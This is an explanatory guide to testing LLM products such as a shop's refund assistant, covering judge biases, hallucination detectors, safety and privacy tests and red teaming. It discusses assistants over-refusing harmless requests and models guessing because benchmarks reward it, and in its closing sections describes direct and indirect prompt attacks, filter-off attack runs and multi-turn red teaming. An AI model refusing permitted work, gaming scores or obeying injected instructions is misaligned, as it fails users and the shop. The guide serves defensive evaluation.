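Many teams don't check for these biases at all. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used model judges and found that 36 of them, or 73.5%, reported no bias testing. Thirteen involved no human experts. In response, the researchers proposed MedJUDGE, a framework published in April 2026 that requires every judge to pass three tests:

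| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Present the same content in different orders | Scores vary by less than 5% |
| Format | Score the same content on different scales | Scores vary by less than 5% after conversion to a common scale |
| Length | Compare scores with length for answers of controlled quality | Correlation below 0.2 |

A judge that fails any of these tests should not be used. Further tests check whether it is biased between demographic groups, can tell minor errors from life-threatening ones, favors related models, stays stable over time, and performs well across medical specialties. For uses that could affect patients, deployment must wait until every critical item has been tested.

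Li and colleagues describe the pass marks as starting points that nobody has yet validated on clinical tasks. The three basic tests also don't check whether the judge's scores are correct, which is the most important question. None of them would catch a judge that passed every answer, because it would give the same score regardless of order, scale or length. MedJUDGE separately calls for a comparison with experts, and the basic tests are of little use without it.

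Taking a majority vote among several judges helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues estimate that this rises to about 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, which they consider plausible for judges from the same family. The team would then triple its judging costs to remove about a quarter of the errors.

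### When a judge finds a fault and the release gate ignores it

A judge can also detect a fault without the team learning about it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic release gate failed none of them.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the contents of the customer's basket or in the order confirmation step. The rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". This did not affect the result, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in code.

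This is one company's account of its own product, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the causes are easy to check for. Half of the 30 recurring faults that reviewers found belonged to categories missing from the rubric, such as keeping track of the order and handling allergies. A team can test the connection between judge and gate by submitting an obviously bad answer and confirming that the build fails. The correction formula doesn't work for a gate like this one. If the gate passes everything, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the formula's denominator is zero.

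### What model judges are useful for

Model judges are popular mainly because they are cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, or about four cents per answer. They estimated that human grading would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three people per answer at $25 an hour. One person per answer would still have cost over $1,600. The comparison leaves out the cost of the expert labels a team needs to check its own judge, but the team can then reuse the judge many times.

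Judges are also fast and fairly consistent. Developers can have a judge score 400 answers after every change to a prompt, which would be too much work for returns staff. When Norman and colleagues repeated their tests, 16 judges had an average reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench. A judge can therefore help developers spot a sudden drop in the pass rate between two prompts that use the same model, even if neither rate is quite right.

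A judge can also choose which answers people should read. In the earlier example, 119 of the 1,000 answers were bad, and the judge's specificity was only 0.60. It failed 80 answers, about 71 of which were bad. A reviewer who read 80 answers at random would find only nine or ten bad ones. The judge was too inaccurate to settle the release decision, but it helps a reviewer find about seven times as many bad answers for the same amount of reading.

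The other 48 bad answers are among the 920 that the judge passed. hamel.dev recommends keeping some random cases in every batch, because choosing cases with a classifier favours the problems it can already detect. If the reviewer also reads 100 random answers from those the judge passed, about five should be bad. These may reveal a kind of failure that the judge's prompt doesn't mention, and the team can add them to the labelled set for the next version of the judge.

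## How are invented or unsupported claims detected?

A scorer can tell whether the refund assistant asked for a purchase date by reading the conversation. To tell whether "return postage is free" is true, it needs something to compare the claim with. People usually call a claim that fails this comparison a hallucination, but the word covers three different failures, and a test for one can miss the others:

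| Failure | Example from the refund assistant | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim | "You have 30 days to return headphones" | The shop's actual rules |
| An unsupported claim | "Your money will arrive within five working days", when the documents give no timeframe | The documents that the model received |
| An answer where the assistant should have declined | A description of a watch-repair service that the documents never mention | Questions that the documents cannot answer |

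*Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), points out that documents can support a false claim and lack support for a true one. If the shop cut the return period for electronics from 30 days to 14 but left the old page in the folder, the assistant would copy "30 days" from that page. The answer would pass a groundedness test, but the customer could miss the deadline.

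Opinions differ on claims that are true but not supported by the source. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe FaithBench, a dataset of summaries in which annotators marked a detail as "benign" if general knowledge supported it but the article did not. Commey treats such details as critical failures, because users cannot check them against the sources and the model's memory will sometimes be wrong. The stricter view suits the shop, because its rules may differ from those of most shops.

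### Comparing an answer with a reference

The simplest method is to write the correct answer in advance and have a scorer compare the product's answer with it. This works well for short facts, such as a shop's return period. It can also reveal that the product relied on an outdated document, if the writer of the correct answer used the shop's current rules instead of that document.

The reference answer can also be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on fact-checking long research reports, found that experts were better at auditing labels than at getting them right in one attempt. The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds of auditing and revision. When the assistant's answer and the reference answer disagree, someone should therefore check both.

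### Checking claim by claim

A long answer can contain nine correct statements and one serious error, so a single verdict on the whole answer hides a lot. The usual solution comes from FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a text into small factual claims and checks each one against a source of knowledge. By Commey's account, only 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT had support, or 66% when the model could retrieve documents. Those figures describe old models, but the method is still in wide use:

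1. A language model splits the answer into claims that a reader could check one at a time.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "it must be unopened" becomes "software must be unopened to qualify for a refund".
3. A scorer compares each claim with the reference answer or the documents, and marks it as supported, contradicted or undetermined.
4. The team counts the results.

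In this invented example, a customer asks how to return headphones. The reference answer contains six claims:

| Expected claim | What the assistant wrote |
|---|---|
| Electronics must come back within 14 days | Correct |
| The item needs its original packaging | Correct |
| The customer needs a receipt | Correct |
| The refund goes to the original card | Correct |
| The customer pays the return postage | "Return postage is free" |
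| The customer must first fill in an online form | Missing |

Four of the assistant's five claims were correct, so its claim precision is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. It correctly stated four of the six expected claims, so its completeness (also called recall) is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. A team needs both figures because an assistant that wrote only "Electronics must come back within 14 days" would have perfect precision but wouldn't tell the customer to bring a receipt.

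Groundedness uses a similar calculation, but compares the answer with the documents the model received:

groundedness = claims that the documents support ÷ all claims in the answer

Precision and groundedness can differ. If the assistant had added a correct rule about gift wrapping from the policy page, its precision would have fallen because the reference answer doesn't mention gift wrapping, but its groundedness would not have fallen.

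All these percentages depend on how the text is split, which is one reason Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores from different benchmarks. If the splitter had treated the deadline, packaging and receipt as one claim, the same answer would have contained three claims, two of them correct. Precision would have fallen to 67% and completeness to 50%. The shop should therefore use the same splitter and instructions for every build it compares.

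### Was it the search or the model?

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return headphones, and the search step fetches only the general returns page, which gives 30 days for most goods. The model answers "30 days". The answer is false, but it is based on the only page the model had. Rewriting the prompt might make the model more cautious, but it would not retrieve the missing page.

To avoid blaming the model for a missing document, the team tests the two parts separately. Someone first marks which passages answer each test question. The team then runs the search step alone and calculates two measures, here for the first five results:

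- **Recall@5** is the share of all the relevant passages that appear among the first five results.
- **Precision@5** is the share of the first five results that are relevant.

Next, the team gives the model the right passages by hand and grades its answers. Any remaining errors cannot have come from the search step.

The first measure, recall, also limits how many questions the whole product can answer correctly. Suppose 300 questions each have one relevant passage, and the search step finds it for 276 of them, a recall of 92%. An assistant that answers only from its documents can then answer at most 92% of these questions correctly, however good the model is. The shop's specification requires the right return period in 97% of answers, so the recall@5 of about 0.8 that Commey suggests as a starting point would be much too low here.

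When the team later runs the whole product, it can use the fetched passages to sort the results:

| Right passage fetched? | Answer supported by what was fetched? | Answer correct? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | The search step |
| No | No | No | The search step, and a model that should have declined |
| Yes | No | No | The model or the prompt |
| Yes | Yes | No | An outdated document, or a wrong reference answer |
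| No | No | Yes | The model answered from memory and happened to be right |

The last row is the kind of hidden fault that an output test misses.

The refund assistant ends each answer with the name of a policy page, so the team should also check that the page supports the answer. Commey separates the share of citations that support their claims from the share of claims that have a citation. An assistant that names a page after every sentence could still score poorly on the first measure if those pages don't support what it says.

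### The Singapore Airlines test

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test that combined these methods on a search assistant for Singapore Airlines' public website. The assistant answered travel questions from the airline's curated databases, without searching the web. The airline and Resaro, the testing firm, considered five kinds of risk but concentrated on wrong or incomplete answers, because giving a passenger the wrong travel requirements could cost the airline money and damage its reputation.

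The test set had 2,800 questions. A language model generated about two-thirds of them, along with their answers. The rest were altered versions of questions from the airline's internal tests, with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. Testing then had two stages:

1. **The whole product.** A language model split each answer and its reference into claims. A model judge checked whether the reference supported each claim in the answer (precision) and whether the answer contained each claim in the reference (recall). Resaro combined the two into an F1 score.
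2. **The parts.** Resaro measured whether the fetched documents supported the answer, whether the search step fetched irrelevant documents, and whether it missed necessary ones.

Resaro ran both stages on ordinary and altered questions. If retrieval got worse only on misspelled questions, for example, the airline would know to work on the search step.

Resaro concludes that the first stage helps an organisation decide whether to deploy and the second shows what to repair. It doesn't publish the assistant's scores, so readers can't tell how often the assistant was wrong or whether the test led to improvements. Resaro also doesn't report how often its judge agreed with people. It suggests that future tests run each question several times and give more weight to important claims.

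### How accurate are groundedness detectors?

Most of these tests use automated detectors for the comparison, and the detectors make many mistakes. Researchers usually report a detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its sensitivity (here, the share of supported claims it accepts) and its specificity (the share of unsupported claims it rejects). Random guessing would give 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims, each with a source document and a human label. In mid-November 2026, the best published system had a balanced accuracy of 79.45%, and their own had 79.51%, which is effectively a tie. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have released their predictions so others can check the score.

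Their system consults up to three models from different companies and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. It did especially well on summaries of full-length news articles, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for one of its models used alone. The difference came largely from reading the summaries one sentence at a time, which made a single wrong detail easier to spot. On claims from Wikipedia, the same strictness often led the system to reject fair paraphrases, and it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for that model alone.

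Splitting a text into separate claims does not always improve detection. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on four datasets, using both whole summaries and separate claims. Splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of a small version of the MiniCheck detector from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered a larger version's from 73.5% to 71.2%. No standard method averaged more than 78%.

FaithBench is harder because it uses articles on which detectors often disagreed. In *FaithBench* (2024), all the detectors scored close to 50%. A year later, the best standard method tested by Tamber and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, although part of the improvement may come from leaving out ambiguous cases. When they showed the judge nine other summaries of the same article with people's notes on the errors, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. A shop could adapt this idea because it runs the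 same questions on every build. Staff could label a few answers to each question once, and the judge could use them as examples from then on.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with respectable accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, because hallucinations are usually much rarer than sound answers. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers contain a hallucination, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound answers. In 1,000 answers:

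| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Sound** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (about 30%) are correct. If 30% of answers contained hallucinations, about 77% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Hobbs and Hinson tested their system on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from supplied documents, in which 1,269 of the 16,371 claims (about 8%) lacked support. The system flagged 90.8% of the unsupported claims but also 15.1% of the supported ones. This produced about 1,150 correct alarms and 2,280 false ones, so only a third of the alarms were right. One of the system's models, used alone, flagged 78.9% of the unsupported claims and 7.3% of the supported ones, so nearly half of its alarms were right. The full system had the higher balanced accuracy, but a reviewer working through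 its alarms would have to check more false ones.

If the detector in the table were used as an output filter, it would block 95 good answers to stop 40 bad ones. Like an imperfect model judge, it is more useful for choosing which test answers people should read. The team could also run a second detector on the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the answers flagged by both would be hallucinations, but the two detectors together would miss 18 of the 50 hallucinations.

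The detector flagged 13.5% of answers when the true rate was 5%, so the share of flagged answers also needs the correction used for a judge's error rates.

Published rates need similar caution. The company Vectara uses an automated detector to rank models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. This suggests newer models don't reliably stay closer to their sources, but the detector's mistakes may explain some of the differences.

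### Sampling several answers

When a team has neither a reference answer nor a suitable document to check against, it can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The idea is that the answers will tend to match if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is inventing one.

Two methods made this approach popular. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, checks whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, works as follows:

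1. The tester samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. A model groups answers that mean the same thing, so "14 days" and "two weeks" go together.
3. The tester calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

   entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and Σ means summing over all groups. If all ten answers give 14 days, the entropy is 0. If six give 14 days, three give 30 and one gives 28, it is about 0.90. If all ten answers differ, it is 2.30. A high value means the model may be guessing.

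The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the search step always fetches last year's policy, all ten answers will give the same wrong deadline and the entropy will be 0. Sampling also takes more computation, since both methods need 5 to 20 answers per question, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026).

Recent tests have been less favourable than the early ones. They mostly use AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy originally scored 79%, but *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, found that it scored only 59% to 66% on question answering, depending on the model. The better version of SelfCheckGPT scored 63% to 74%. The main tests used small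 open models, and GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, so the figures may differ for a current commercial model.

Counting the words that sampled answers share can sometimes work as well as more complex methods. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that this method was statistically tied with both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on trivia questions. The two models tested had only 3 billion parameters and answered so few questions correctly that the results are imprecise. Word counting also suits short trivia answers better than long explanations.

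Part of the earlier success came from badly constructed benchmarks. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets put both the correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt. On one of these four, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 98%, although it used no information from the model. On RAGTruth, which doesn't have this flaw, all 22 methods scored between 43% and 57%, and none was significantly better than chance.

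Li and colleagues got better results on the same dataset. SelfCheckGPT scored 61% to 71%, and one method that reads a model's internal signals reached 84%. The labels may explain some of the difference, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used labels from human experts. RAGTruth's experts had labelled answers by older models, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have measured one model's uncertainty about another model's text. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the shop should treat disagreement between samples as a reason to read an answer, not as a way to estimate a hallucination rate.

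### Questions with no answer or a false premise

Besides checking the answers a product gives, a team has to write test questions that should get no answer. IMDA recommends testing a product on topics outside its domain to check that it responds suitably and does not invent anything.

The hardest cases look ordinary. In Commey's example, a customer asks whether a software company's business plan includes single sign-on. The fetched page lists shared workspaces and priority support but not single sign-on, yet the model says yes. For the refund assistant, a useful test question would be "How long is the warranty on headphones?" when the documents cover only laptop warranties.

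Another kind of question contains a false premise, such as "Now that you've extended returns to 60 days, can I send back my coat?" The assistant passes only if it corrects the mistake. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist. Any confident description must be invented, so testers don't need a reference answer. The models behaved much as they did with rare but real concepts, which makes the results relevant to specialised fields where good reference answers are scarce. The shop could test its assistant in the same way by asking about the benefits of a loyalty card it has never offered.

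To catch an assistant that declines every question, the team pairs each unanswerable question with a similar one that the documents answer, here one about the laptop warranty, and reports results for the two groups separately. The refund assistant's code records when it hands a customer to staff, so a simple rule can check whether that happened. The team needs a model judge only when the assistant declines in its own words.

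### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

A test can encourage hallucination if it gives a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that most tests of language models score answers this way.

The argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

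Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the second part explains why this has not fully worked. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. Developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks in effect reward guessing.

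Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3, which is also the figure in a summary by UNU, the United Nations University. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

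p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 75%. A model with 60% confidence would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last row applies the 3-point penalty to them:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
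|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, so the penalty reverses the ranking. Both penalized scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. This comparison is a little unfair because the models had not been told about the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the target included in the instructions.

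The same problem can arise at the shop. In an invented example, one build answers all 100 questions and gets 90 right. Another gets 83 right and 2 wrong, and hands over the other 15. The first build scores higher on accuracy, 90 to 83, but with a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, the second scores higher, 77 to 60.

The remedy may well not be enough. It works only if a model's confidence reliably separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, small models' stated confidence had an AUROC of only 62% to 68% on question answering, so a model that relied on it would decline many questions it could have answered correctly and still get others wrong. The incentive also has sources besides benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, and that using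 models as judges makes the problem worse.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their scheme. It treats all errors as equally bad and does not distinguish a biography with one false detail from one with ten. It also allows only one way to express doubt, whereas a good assistant might leave out an uncertain detail or ask a question. They prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but they do not test whether changing the benchmarks would reduce hallucination. The argument also seems less able to explain errors in summaries, where the model has the source text and doesn't need to guess.

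A target such as 75% is arbitrary in a general benchmark, because the harm from an error varies so much between uses, but a team testing one product can work out its own target. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each correct answer saves the shop £2 of staff time compared with a handover, and each wrong answer costs £6 in complaints and goodwill refunds. A wrong answer then costs three times what a right one saves, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer cost £18, the penalty would be 9 points and the target would be 90%.

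## How are harmful outputs, data leaks and attacks tested?

An assistant can state every return period correctly and still insult a customer, reveal someone's address or promise a refund that the policy forbids. Accuracy tests rarely expose these failures, because most of their questions resemble those of customers who just want an answer. Safety testers deliberately send requests that could cause such failures. They first need to know what would count as harm in the product they are testing.

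### Fitting a list of risks to the product

Public lists of AI risks are long, and many of the risks will not matter to a given product. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) gives two contrasting examples. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry about hateful content, but a wrong technical figure could be dangerous. A companion chatbot must not abuse a lonely user, though it can get some facts wrong.

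Researchers at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) suggest starting from published lists of risks and the law, then working out how each risk would appear in the product. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff should check the result. A category is worth splitting only if its parts need different responses. For example, GovTech separates discriminatory remarks from calls for violence because the first might lead to a warning for the user and the second to a ban.

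The shop's list might begin like this:

| General risk | How it could appear at the shop | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or insulting content | An angry customer tries to draw it into abuse | Stay polite and return to the refund |
| Unqualified advice | A customer asks whether a scorched heater is safe to use | Give no verdict and pass the question to staff |
| Self-harm | A customer mentions it in a complaint | Give a fixed message with a crisis line, and alert staff |
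| Data leak | Someone asks where another customer lives | Decline |
| Manipulation | Someone tries to talk it into an extra 30 days | State the real deadline |

The right behaviour depends on the product's purpose. IMDA notes that a travel chatbot may reasonably decline to give emotional support, while the same refusal from a mental health chatbot could do harm. Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot whose owner may want it to avoid any conversation about self-harm because of liability. If the chatbot gave a kind and sensible reply anyway, a general-purpose safety classifier would miss the breach because the reply contains nothing toxic.

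For each risk, testers then vary how explicitly harmful their requests are. IMDA recommends including plainly malicious requests, ambiguous ones, and ordinary questions that might still get a bad reply. Google warns developers in its safety guidance that subtle requests are harder for models and their safeguards to catch than explicit ones.

Ready-made tests can cover the more universal harms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* include 100 prompts for each of several categories, such as violent crime and hate, but only 25 each for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice. By the rule of three, a product that passes all 100 prompts in a category could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, or up to about 12% if the category has only 25 prompts.

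### GovTech's tests of two public chatbots

Goh and colleagues applied their method to two chatbots that the agency was about to open to the public. They chose three broad categories of risk:

- **Undesirable content** covers hate, insults, sexual material, violence, self-harm and other misconduct.
- **Specialised advice** covers legal, financial and medical questions, because people may put too much trust in a government chatbot.
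- **Political content** covers domestic politics, foreign affairs, and policies on race and religion, on which the public service has to stay neutral.

Teams could leave out tests that did not suit their product. A chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical matters, so its team would skip the tests for medical advice.

The researchers assembled 1,600 basic prompts and combined them with known types of attack to produce 33,600 harder ones. Each prompt targeted one risk, so that a failure pointed to one problem. Some prompts were in Singlish, a colloquial form of English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, and the definition of hateful content followed Singapore's law. The researchers tested each chatbot as a whole, from outside, and used refusals as a practical sign of safe behaviour.

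The two chatbots responded quite differently, which the researchers attribute to their configuration and context. Model judges recognised refusals best, since one judge could identify them in both chatbots despite their different wording. The tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them before release, and the officials responsible became more confident in the products.

Goh and colleagues do not publish the safety scores or describe the faults that the developers fixed, so their study is better evidence that such testing is practical than that it made the chatbots much safer. The test was also narrower than the number of prompts suggests. There are exactly 21 harder prompts for every basic one, so the harder prompts are variations on the same 1,600 requests. Testers can use them to find which kinds of attack weaken a chatbot, but they add no new subjects. All the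 prompts were single messages, and the researchers planned to add longer conversations later.

They said they wanted only a rough measure of how well a product resists simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user. They point out that a poor score doesn't have to rule out release, because measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely.

GovTech turned this work into Litmus, the testing service with the default threshold of 95% safe responses. Developers can connect it to the software that builds each new version of their product, so the tests run automatically. GovTech still labels Litmus a "proof of concept" on its product page.

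A product could give 80 unsafe replies to Litmus's 1,600 prompts and still reach 95%. IMDA explains that most users are harmless, some will casually try to derail a chatbot, and no product can resist every inventive attack. The 5% is a share of hostile prompts, which are a small part of real use. If one in 100 messages to the refund assistant were such an attack (an invented figure), a 5% failure rate would mean these attacks produced one unsafe reply per 2,000 messages.

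This reasoning works for rude or embarrassing replies, but not for dangerous ones. Litmus therefore has a second rule that requires investigation and a remedy for even a single high-stakes failure, such as harmful medical advice, whatever the overall score. The team has to decide in advance which failures are that serious.

### Over-refusal

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their safety scores do not measure usefulness. A product that refused every request would get a perfect score on GovTech's tests if the scorer counted every refusal as safe. Testers therefore add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. At the shop, a customer could ask how to return a kitchen knife or complain that a game "killed" a console.

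In this invented example, the shop tests 200 requests of each kind:

| | Assistant helps | Assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | 188 (correct) | 12 (over-refusal) |
| **Harmful request** | 6 (safety failure) | 194 (correct) |

The assistant handled 97% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones correctly. A version that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones. Its combined score would be 50%, compared with the assistant's 95.5%, but the difference is this clear only because the set has equal numbers of each kind. If 380 of the 400 requests were harmful, refusing everything would score 95%. The shop should test both kinds in the same run and set a separate threshold for each.

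XSTest, a well-known public test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. IMDA warns that a product with a narrow purpose may be right to decline many of the safe prompts because they are unrelated to its job. For example, a refund assistant that declines to answer a history question is following its instructions.

In GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, each model answers the same 50 hostile prompts in four Singaporean settings, and a model judge sorts the replies into "reject", "reframe" (steering the user towards something safe) and "engage". Reframing counts as a success. A customer who threatens a courier over a late refund probably needs this kind of reply, since she still has a refund to sort out.

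A filter may be the cause when the assistant makes either kind of mistake. Many filters score each message and block any that score above a set limit. IMDA recommends looking up the scores for the failures. Suppose the shop's input filter blocks anything above 0.8, and an abusive message gets through. If the message scored 0.75, the developers could lower the limit, then rerun the harmless requests to see how many are now blocked. If it scored 0.05, the filter did not detect the abuse, and the shop needs another filter or an extra rule.

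### Private data

According to IMDA, language products can reveal private data from the model's training data, the documents that the search step can reach, what users type, and the product's own configuration. The most effective protection is to keep sensitive data out of the product. For example, the refund assistant needs access to the returns policy, but not to old complaints that contain names and addresses.

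Some products can't work without private data. If the shop later let the assistant look up orders, testers could check for leaks as follows:

1. They fill an isolated copy of the product with invented customers, whose names, addresses and card numbers exist nowhere else.
2. They ask for these details in different roles, such as a stranger, a relative or someone claiming to work for the shop.
3. Code searches every output for the invented details. Any match in a reply to the wrong person is a leak.
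4. A person reads a sample of the remaining outputs, because code won't notice a description that identifies someone without repeating a stored detail.
5. Testers also ask for details that the customer is entitled to, such as the status of her own order. An assistant that refuses these has failed too.

General benchmarks are little help in testing for data leaks. The AI Verify Foundation's collection includes 100 privacy prompts, but IMDA points out that no public test can cover the particular records a given product can access.

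The fix may also have to be made outside the model. If customers don't log in, for example, no system prompt can give the assistant a reliable way to tell who is asking. IMDA counts the system prompt itself as sensitive. Passwords should be kept out of it because a leaked password would do the shop great damage, whereas a leaked instruction to answer only from the policy documents would do little.

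### Attacks in messages and documents

In a prompt attack, someone writes text meant to make the product ignore its instructions. A direct attack comes from the user. An indirect attack is placed in something the product reads, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file, and the user may not know it is there. These attacks are possible because the model receives its instructions, the documents and the user's question together as text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction.

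Google's guidance sorts attacks into three groups by target, all of which a team would miss if it tested only for offensive language. Attacks on integrity make the product do something unauthorised, attacks on privacy extract information, and attacks on availability slow the service down or run up its costs.

To test for indirect attacks, the shop would first list every way outsiders' text can reach the model. The assistant now reads only the shop's own policy pages, so the risk is low, but it would rise sharply if the assistant also read product reviews or customers' attachments. Testers would then place a document containing a harmless instruction in an isolated copy of the product, ask an ordinary question, and check whether the assistant answered the question or followed the instruction. They should repeat the question with a clean version of the document to check that the assistant still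 uses documents of that type.

Running the same attacks with the input filter switched off shows how much the product depends on it. Suppose the product resists 98 of 100 attacks with the filter but only 60 without it (invented figures). The model itself is then easy to attack, and anyone who finds wording the filter does not recognise has a good chance of succeeding.

The damage an attack can cause depends on what the product can do. The refund assistant explains rules and cannot pay anyone, so a successful attack would produce a false promise. If the shop connected it to the payment system, the same weakness could cost money directly, and the earlier test results would no longer be enough.

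### Why teams need both fixed tests and red teaming

Fixed tests allow fair comparisons between builds. A team can send the same 400 requests to every build and see whether the failure rate has changed. But fixed tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and most of these tests consist of single messages.

Red teamers adapt to the product's responses. If the assistant gives a hesitant answer about a deadline, they can press the point, change the subject and come back to it. IMDA distinguishes targeted red teaming, in which testers look for particular harms, from open-ended red teaming, in which they look for unexpected problems. Targeted red teaming needs experts in the harm concerned, such as doctors or lawyers, while open-ended red teaming works better with a mixture of people, including ordinary users. IMDA also advises limiting testers' exposure to distressing material and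 giving them support.

The testing firm AIDX tested a public chatbot that gives health information for Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. It ran about 500 benchmark cases and 700 hostile prompts, using 14 types of attack. It also had an AI agent press the chatbot over several turns and found that misinformation could build up gradually, which tests of single messages could not have shown. The testers concluded that artificial prompts were not enough without realistic user behaviour.

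The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot reached a similar view. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), simulated multi-turn conversations can reveal behaviour that static tests often miss. Prism Eval, one of the testers, used automated red teaming, in which a model writes a hostile prompt, a model judge rates the chatbot's reply, and the first model revises the prompt and tries again. This is much cheaper than employing people, but if the judge mistakes an acceptable reply for a failure, later prompts will be revised to produce more replies like it.

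Red teaming, like an automated search for failures, cannot estimate how often customers will encounter a problem, but it can show whether a product has become harder to break. One of IMDA's measures is the number of turns before the first unsafe reply. If the old build typically produced one after three turns and the new build after nine, the developers have made progress, provided the testers were equally skilled and persistent both times.

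### Turning a finding into a permanent test

A red-team finding is easy to lose. The developers change the prompt, the attack stops working, and six months later another change brings the fault back. To prevent this, the team turns the finding into a stored case. Suppose a red teamer gets the refund assistant to promise a refund after 60 days:

1. **Save everything.** The team keeps the whole conversation, the documents that the search step fetched, and the version of the build.
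2. **Repeat it.** The assistant's answers vary, so the team runs the conversation 20 times. The false promise appears once.
3. **Write down the rule.** If the specification doesn't say that the assistant must never promise an exception, someone adds it.
4. **Add relatives.** Testers write other conversations that exploit the same weakness, and some harmless ones that resemble them. They keep a few back from the developers.
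5. **Fix and rerun.** The developers make a change and run the complete test set, including the harmless requests.
6. **Keep the case.** It stays in the regression tests for every later build.

The team should test the repair with repeated runs, as in step 2, because a few runs can miss an intermittent fault. If the fault appears in 5% of runs and the repair does nothing, 20 new runs will all pass about 36% of the time, and 60 will all pass about 5% of the time.

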